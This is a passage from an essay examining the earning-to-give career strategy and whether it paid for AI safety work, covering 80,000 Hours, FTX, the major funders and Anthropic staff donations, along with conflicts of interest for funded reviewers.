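A donor may also not know where to give. Tomasik estimates that private-sector jobs might pay 3, 5 or 15 times as much as nonprofit ones, while some donations do 20, 50 or 100 times as much good as others. Someone who earns 15 times as much but gives to a charity one-twentieth as effective does only three-quarters as much good with her donations. A few years of research or charity work may be worth more than the salary if they lead her to a much better cause. Tomasik left Microsoft partly for this reason. Not every donor needs to do the same, because one person's findings can guide many people's gifts. As Tomasik says, a donor can also befriend or hire experts.

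The case for earning money to donate is weakest when a cause has nobody to hire. Such a cause is talent-limited, meaning that it is held back mainly by a lack of suitable people. New and obscure causes are often talent-limited, because the only person willing to start the work may be the one considering a career in banking, and if she chooses banking, she will have nobody to fund. Vegan Outreach, by contrast, was funding-limited, or held back mainly by a lack of money. As Tomasik describes it, the group had eager recruits but couldn't afford to employ them.

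Finally, a writer or campaigner may change what other people fund. Tomasik's example is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of AI that far surpasses human abilities. Tomasik says the book, along with earlier work by others, led to a $10 million donation from Elon Musk in January 2015 and £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust that December. Musk's gift alone was more than the donor in the 2007 editorial would give in 45 years.

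The example is also an extreme success that Tomasik chose after the fact. If one such author in fifty attracted $10 million and the rest attracted nothing, the average would be $200,000, or one year of that donor's giving. Tomasik says that influencing ideas is riskier than earning and that he can't tell which does more good on average. A donor could also pay several people to write, or write essays urging others to earn and pay writers, and so on. He thinks each strategy eventually runs short of something it needs, so the best choice depends on what is scarce at the time.

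### The closing rule

Tomasik ends with a guideline based on scarcity:

- If there are many effective charities and too little money for them, earn, or persuade others to earn and give.
- If there is plenty of money and too few charities worth funding, work on those charities until they deserve donations.
- If the two are roughly in balance, follow comparative advantage, comparing yourself with other altruists.

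Christiano would reduce this to the last test. If a cause has many enthusiastic applicants, its next hire will be good and cheap, so most people will do more good by earning money to donate. Otherwise, the next hire will be weak or expensive, and a committed person should probably take the job. A job-seeker can ask a charity whether it would prefer to employ her or receive a certain sum each year, but the charity has reason to prefer the employee, since a donor might later give to someone else. Christiano would instead compare her with the next person the charity would hire.

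The rule also doesn't imply that most people should go into business. One high earner can support several charity workers, so Tomasik expects most altruists to do something other than earn, unless there are already far more altruists than charities can employ. In Christiano's version, if a cause needs two direct workers for every donor, the one-third of its supporters who are best suited to earning should earn. In 2015 Tomasik wrote that most of the organisations he supported were short of money, though a few others in the movement were short of talent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, expected the movement as a whole to have plenty of money in the long run. Both may have been right, since each cause has its own donors, and work on AI risk has to be judged separately.

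### Enjoying the job

Tomasik thinks doing what you love is good advice within reason, because people burn out in jobs they dislike. In *Why I stopped Earning to Give*, Simon K describes losing interest in his job. He worked for two and a half years in the mergers and acquisitions team of a Swedish industrial conglomerate, and left in mid-2014 to study philosophy. He could put in the hours and do routine tasks well, but he struggled with work that needed imagination, such as deciding which companies to buy, because the answers hardly mattered to him. He expected to lose out to colleagues who cared about the business for its own sake. If he is right, estimates of what a donor could earn are too high for people who take a job only for the money.

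Simon K's second reason was that he could find only a couple of organisations he wanted to fund, each with fewer than five full-time staff. His third was that he cares about animal suffering and had colleagues who hunted and fished and talked over lunch about how the meat tasted.

None of this had much troubled Tomasik at Microsoft. He enjoyed programming, and arguing about philosophy made him friends at work. He also thought groups such as the Humane Slaughter Association needed plenty more money. Simon K had similar concerns and was involved with the institute Tomasik co-founded, so their disagreement shows how much the choice depends on temperament. Tomasik suggests that anyone who is unsure should try business first, since moving from business to activism is usually easier than the reverse.

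### Whether anyone has to do the most good

In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi rejects the idea that people must choose the career that does the most good, whether through earning or direct work. He calls this the maximalist view and cites Unger as an example. He compares choosing a career to choosing a spouse. Stella wants to marry Truman, and the marriage would delight her, her family and their friends, but it would make Truman miserable. Truman has no duty to marry her, even if it would increase happiness overall, because the decision shapes who he will become. Cholbi thinks a career does this too, so people may choose one largely to suit themselves, provided it isn't inherently wrong.

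Cholbi is stricter about particular jobs within a career. Gina, a biochemist, can do laboratory research that she would enjoy and that may lead to treatments for unpleasant diseases, or she can lobby for approval of a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi says she may choose the research. If she had to take the lobbying job, she would also have to take every similar job that came after it. Several of her classmates could also do the lobbying, and she owes only her fair share, which is what she would have to do if everyone else did their part.

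Cholbi doesn't say how large a fair share is, except that people with comfortable lives and many opportunities probably owe more. That includes most of the graduates Tomasik was addressing. Cholbi also thinks people whose jobs do little good should make up for it by volunteering or giving. His argument is a good reply to Unger, who thinks many professors act wrongly by not leaving for better-paid work. But it isn't an objection to Tomasik, because he was advising people who already want to do as much good as they can, and he never says they must earn to give.

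### Mills and the interests of capital

In a debate with Todd and Farquhar of 80,000 Hours (*Oxford Left Review*, Issue 7, 2012), Pete Mills's main objection is political. A donor in finance can give more when her firm makes more profit. Mills argues that her interests are therefore "aligned with the interests of capital", and that she has reason to be suspicious of anything that threatens profits, from taxes on the rich to a strike at a factory abroad. He also doubts that a successful banker could publicly criticise her employer and keep her job. In his view, she therefore uses money earned from an unjust system to treat its effects while staying quiet about its causes.

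Todd and Farquhar reply that such donors are making a strategic choice and would switch to campaigning if they thought it would do more good. Some well-paid jobs, such as medicine, also don't prop up capitalism. Todd and Farquhar estimate that a moderately successful donor could pay for a million malaria nets and save more than 2,000 lives. Mills answers that estimates like this favour whatever is easy to count, and asks what the expected value of the civil rights movement was. Todd and Farquhar admit that the nets a banker pays for are hard to compare with a campaigner's work among trade unionists. But they say that someone who wants to make a difference has no reason to choose a career if nobody can estimate the good it does.

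A reader of *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist* made a stronger version of Mills's case. One activist who leaves for a bank hardly affects a movement's chances, so the advice may be right for her, but if thousands follow it, the movement may lose the people it needs to succeed. Another reader answered that 80,000 Hours advises the next person making the decision, and would change its advice if too many people left. This would work only if the organisation noticed in time.

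Todd and Farquhar's reply about strategy assumes that a donor will keep her views through years among people who don't share them. Tomasik is less sure. In an appendix on the website Reducing Suffering, he advises against joining a company to reform it, partly because the reformer's colleagues may change her more than she changes them. Someone who joins for the salary faces the same risk. He also thinks outside pressure works better, and cites the nearly 200 American companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs after a handful of activists campaigned against them.

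Donors can pay for campaigns like that, which partly answers Mills, but the answer is weaker when a campaign threatens the donor's own income. A software engineer can fund activists against factory farming without risk to his salary, but a banker who pays for a campaign to tax banks is helping to reduce her own future donations.

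## Did earning to give pay for work on AI risk?

Earning to give has probably paid for only a small part of the work on AI risk. Most of the money has come from people who founded technology companies, became rich and then decided to give. Much larger sums may soon come from the founders and staff of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, but many of them seem to have joined more for the work than for the pay. The best-known person who followed Tomasik's advice and then funded AI safety is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune depended on fraud.

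### How the idea reached Wall Street

80,000 Hours began recommending earning to give in 2011. In February 2013, MacAskill wrote on Practical Ethics that some people he knew who were earning to give were making six-figure donations within eighteen months of starting work. The public radio station WNYC covered his argument that month in *Want to Give Back?* (2013).

A few months later, Dylan Matthews's Washington Post article *Join Wall Street. Save the world* profiled Jason Trigg, who wrote trading software for a hedge fund. According to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *How to save the world* (2013), an analyst at his firm could earn well over $100,000 a year, and the Against Malaria Foundation estimated that $2,500 would save a life. By that estimate, half of a $100,000 salary would save about 20 people a year. The columnist David Brooks objected that Trigg risked turning himself into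 a means to an end, and that someone who cares most about dying children in Africa should probably go there. 80,000 Hours replied that the children's lives are ends too, and that hundreds of people would die if Trigg quit and stopped giving, though at 20 people a year he would need about ten years to save 200.

Matt Wage became the other standard example. He studied philosophy at Princeton under Peter Singer, turned down a place at Oxford and joined an arbitrage trading firm in 2012. He told Kristof (2015), in *The Trader Who Donates Half His Pay*, that he gave away more than $100,000 in 2013, about half his pretax income. Kristof names the Against Malaria Foundation as one of Wage's main charities. Wage and Trigg show that young people would act on the advice, but their publicised gifts paid for malaria nets rather than AI research.

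By then 80,000 Hours was trying to correct the impression that it wanted everyone to earn to give. In July 2015 it published a poll of four staff members on what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should aim to earn to give in the long term, assuming the graduates were open to any career (80,000 Hours, 2015). They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. MacAskill, who wrote the post, gave several reasons for the low figures. Organisations in the movement reported that they were shorter of talent than of money, and one large foundation, Good Ventures, planned to spend billions over the next few decades. Research on AI risk had been extremely obscure a couple of years earlier, but now Elon Musk and others were putting millions into it. MacAskill regretted how he had presented earning to give in the early days, because he hadn't realised how firmly the idea would stick. But he still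 thought too few altruistic people outside the movement considered it.

He also noted that very small fields, including AI safety, might later find ways to spend much more. Hurford, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, answered that the right share was closer to 50% and might be as high as 80%, partly because each staff member at these organisations creates room for a lot of donations.

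80,000 Hours' current advice is close to MacAskill's. Its *Earning to give* says that earning to give isn't usually the best option but that some readers should consider it. It suits people who are good at a well-paid job and have no equally good opening in direct work, or who are very unsure which cause matters most. The job should be harmless, and donors typically give 20% to 50% of their salary. The example is Kaufman, who could give $125,000 a year from a $250,000 Google salary, while the head of a small charity might earn $65,000. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics through wastewater.

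It is hard to say how much of this goes back to Tomasik's essay. He supplied the name, and he says the Washington Post article helped make it well known. Kaufman credited the essay in *History of Earning to Give II*, but he was asking who published first, not who had read it. 80,000 Hours's current page names Wesley and Engels as forerunners but not Tomasik. Wage is known to have been taught by Singer. Tomasik may have influenced the movement through conversations and mailing lists that left little trace, but publishing first isn't evidence that he did.

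### Who pays for AI safety

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who set up Good Ventures in 2011. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, but doesn't give a percentage.

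The *AI safety funder bulletin* has rough figures that allow an estimate. Its largest entries are these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Large donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
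| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |

With the smaller funders, the total for 2025 comes to about $550 million, of which Coefficient supplied roughly 70%. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure of $351 million, covering technical safety, security and training people for the field, but using it barely changes the share. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied about 6%. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* gives his fund's total as $34 million, with 86% going to AI. Two company founders and their families therefore paid for about three-quarters of the work, and neither founder is known to have gone into business in order to give.

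Nobody has measured how much came from people who took a job in order to donate. Some of them probably give through Longview or the smaller funds, and these totals miss others who give directly to charities. The accounts of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, give an idea of the proportions. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from small donors, $1.6 million in matching money from Tallinn's fund, and a separate $10 million from Moskovitz. In MIRI's *Top Contributors*, the largest recent supporter is Open Philanthropy, which has given $15.9 million over the years. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given $5.4 million, and several less famous people have given between $500,000 and $800,000 each. A long career of earning to give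 might produce sums like those last ones, although MIRI doesn't say how these donors chose their jobs.

The donor in Tomasik's 2007 editorial gave $200,000 a year. Matching what Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2025 would have taken 2,000 donors like her. A small research group could still hire someone with her money, but the size of the gap means that the field grew mainly because a few very rich people took an interest in it. Tomasik's other suggestion, persuading people like them, probably did more than earning to give.

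### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried followed the advice on a scale Tomasik hadn't discussed. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill suggested that he earn to give. He became a trader at Jane Street, then founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019. 80,000 Hours used to feature him on its page about earning to give.

In February 2022, Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. By the end of June, the fund had made grants and investments of about $132 million, nearly 15 times what the donor in the editorial would give in 45 years. FTX went bankrupt that November with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

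Charities lost promised grants they had counted on, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The bankruptcy estate also reclaimed money that FTX had already paid out. Effective Ventures, the group of charities that then included 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. A charity that hires people with a grant and then has to repay it may be worse off than if it had never received the money.

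The case doesn't undermine the argument about replaceability. If Bankman-Fried had stayed at Jane Street and donated half his pay, Tomasik's reasoning would apply to him as well as it does to Wage. But the case does show a gap in the essay's warnings. Tomasik told readers to avoid harmful industries and worried that donors might lose their ideals or spend the money on themselves, but he didn't consider a donor who keeps giving and commits crimes to protect the fortune that funds his donations.

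80,000 Hours thinks this danger is slight for an accountant or a doctor but serious for anyone trying to become extremely rich, and it is now unsure how strongly to recommend trying. Yet it also thinks that one extremely rich donor could do more good than all the other people earning to give combined. If most of the expected money comes from a few huge fortunes, the strategy depends most on the people most exposed to temptation. 80,000 Hours suggests that they protect themselves with strong-willed advisers, formal corporate governance, and an advance plan for giving the money away, preferably one that leaves some of the decisions to other people.

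### Anthropic's founders and staff

An engineer who joins an AI company to make AI safer, and becomes a donor after her shares turn out to be worth millions, hasn't followed Tomasik's advice, because she took the job to do direct work. His warning about companies that speed up AI still applies to her.

At Anthropic, the two motives, earning to give and working on safety, are hard to separate. The company offered to match early employees' donations of shares. In the comments on *Preparing for a Flush Future* (Anschell, 2026), Anschell gives the terms as he understands them: people who joined from 2021 to 2024 get three shares donated for every one they give, on up to half of their equity, and later recruits get one for one, on up to a quarter. On those terms, an early employee who donates shares worth $1 million sends $4 million to charity. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) mentions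 a former employee who was asked at his interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and who couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in donation matching. Some of them may well have been both earning to give and working on safety.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated it at $37.8 billion. A fall in the share price could shrink it just as fast. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public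 benefit fund, and has suggested AI's effects on jobs as one use for it. But the company expects to keep much of its AI safety research in-house.

Little of this money has reached charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, although he thinks urgency about AI may make these donors quicker. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to keep their pledges eventually. Stock is more suspicious, because she thinks a utilitarian can often persuade himself that his own luxuries serve the general good, for instance by helping him win over other rich people.

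It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. Charities that give cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals are also preparing for donations, and some staff have already given to political candidates who support AI regulation. But even a small part of the pledge would transform the field. If the founders gave 1% of it to AI safety each year, they would give $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

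### Is AI safety still short of money?

Tomasik concludes that people should earn to give when good charities are short of money, and do the work themselves when there are too few good charities to fund. In October 2025 Coefficient still thought the field was badly underfunded. It estimated that philanthropists had spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as they spent on AI safety in 2024. It also said it could usually point outside donors to grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants.

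Less than a year later, Coefficient was on course to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, up from $168 million in 2024. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation, and took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. It now says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth depends mainly on finding staff. By Tomasik's rule, someone who could do this work well should now do it instead of earning money to fund it.

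Kaufman partly anticipated this in December 2025, when, as Transformer reports, he argued that if a lot of Anthropic money was about to arrive, donations would do more good before it came than after. Suppose a charity expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 raises this year's budget by 10% but next year's by only 1%. The charity also needs time to hire and train people before it can use the larger sum well. Coefficient agrees that money received today is worth more to an organisation than money arriving in two years.

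Kaufman's argument is useful to someone who already has savings, but it gives a graduate choosing a career less reason to earn to give. The graduate's biggest donations would come ten or twenty years from now, long after the field had received the new money. The argument also weakens an advantage Tomasik saw in earning to give, that people can earn now and decide later where to donate.

In February 2026, Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient but was writing in a personal capacity, said he expects earning to give to matter less in future. He advises people to move into direct work, particularly by starting organisations that could use a lot of money. He suggests that if funding for a cause doubles, the next grant may do only half as much good per dollar. This follows if the good done grows with the logarithm of funding, because the good done by an extra dollar is then inversely proportional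 to the total already spent. On the bulletin's figures, funding for AI safety will rise from about $550 million in 2025 to about $1.8 billion in 2026. Under that assumption, an extra dollar would do roughly 30% as much good as it did a year earlier.

That is probably too pessimistic, because the formula assumes opportunities stay the same while the money grows. Coefficient says progress in AI has given researchers better tools and brought more qualified people into the field. It is recruiting donors, so it has an interest in saying that more money would help, but the large grants it is making suggest it believes this.

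Some donations also remain useful however much Anthropic's founders give. American law limits what each person can give to a political candidate, so a billionaire can't replace a hundred small donors. Many policy groups don't want most of their income to come from one source, and in some cases a dollar from someone else allows Good Ventures to give another dollar. A conservative group may need conservative donors, and a European group may need European ones. People who earn to give in ordinary jobs can meet these needs, but there aren't enough of them to make earning to give the best career for most people who care about AI risk.

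### When AI companies' money pays for their critics

A charity that assesses AI companies has to care where its money comes from, but the essay treats money as interchangeable. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to call for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision and is married to Anthropic's president, acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review it.

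METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it usually applies tighter limits and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety have no published policy on gifts from employees of AI companies.

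Critics think this could cause harm even if donors never interfere. People who work at AI companies may sincerely prefer research that makes their employer's products safer to campaigns that would stop their employer from building them. Over time, the research groups would grow and the campaign groups would struggle. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the accusation.

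The philosopher Leif Wenar agrees that it is risky to pay people to hold you accountable, and wants rules that bind the whole industry. But he would be enthusiastic if Anthropic's staff spent their money on improving AI companies, since that is the subject they know best. There is also some evidence against the critics' prediction. Transformer expected MIRI to get little from sales of Anthropic shares, because MIRI wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. Yet Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor, gave it $10 million, more than five times what it had raised from small donors. One such gift doesn't show what thousands of employees will do, and METR's own rules would stop it from accepting a similar gift from Anthropic's chief executive, though not from a trader like Wage.
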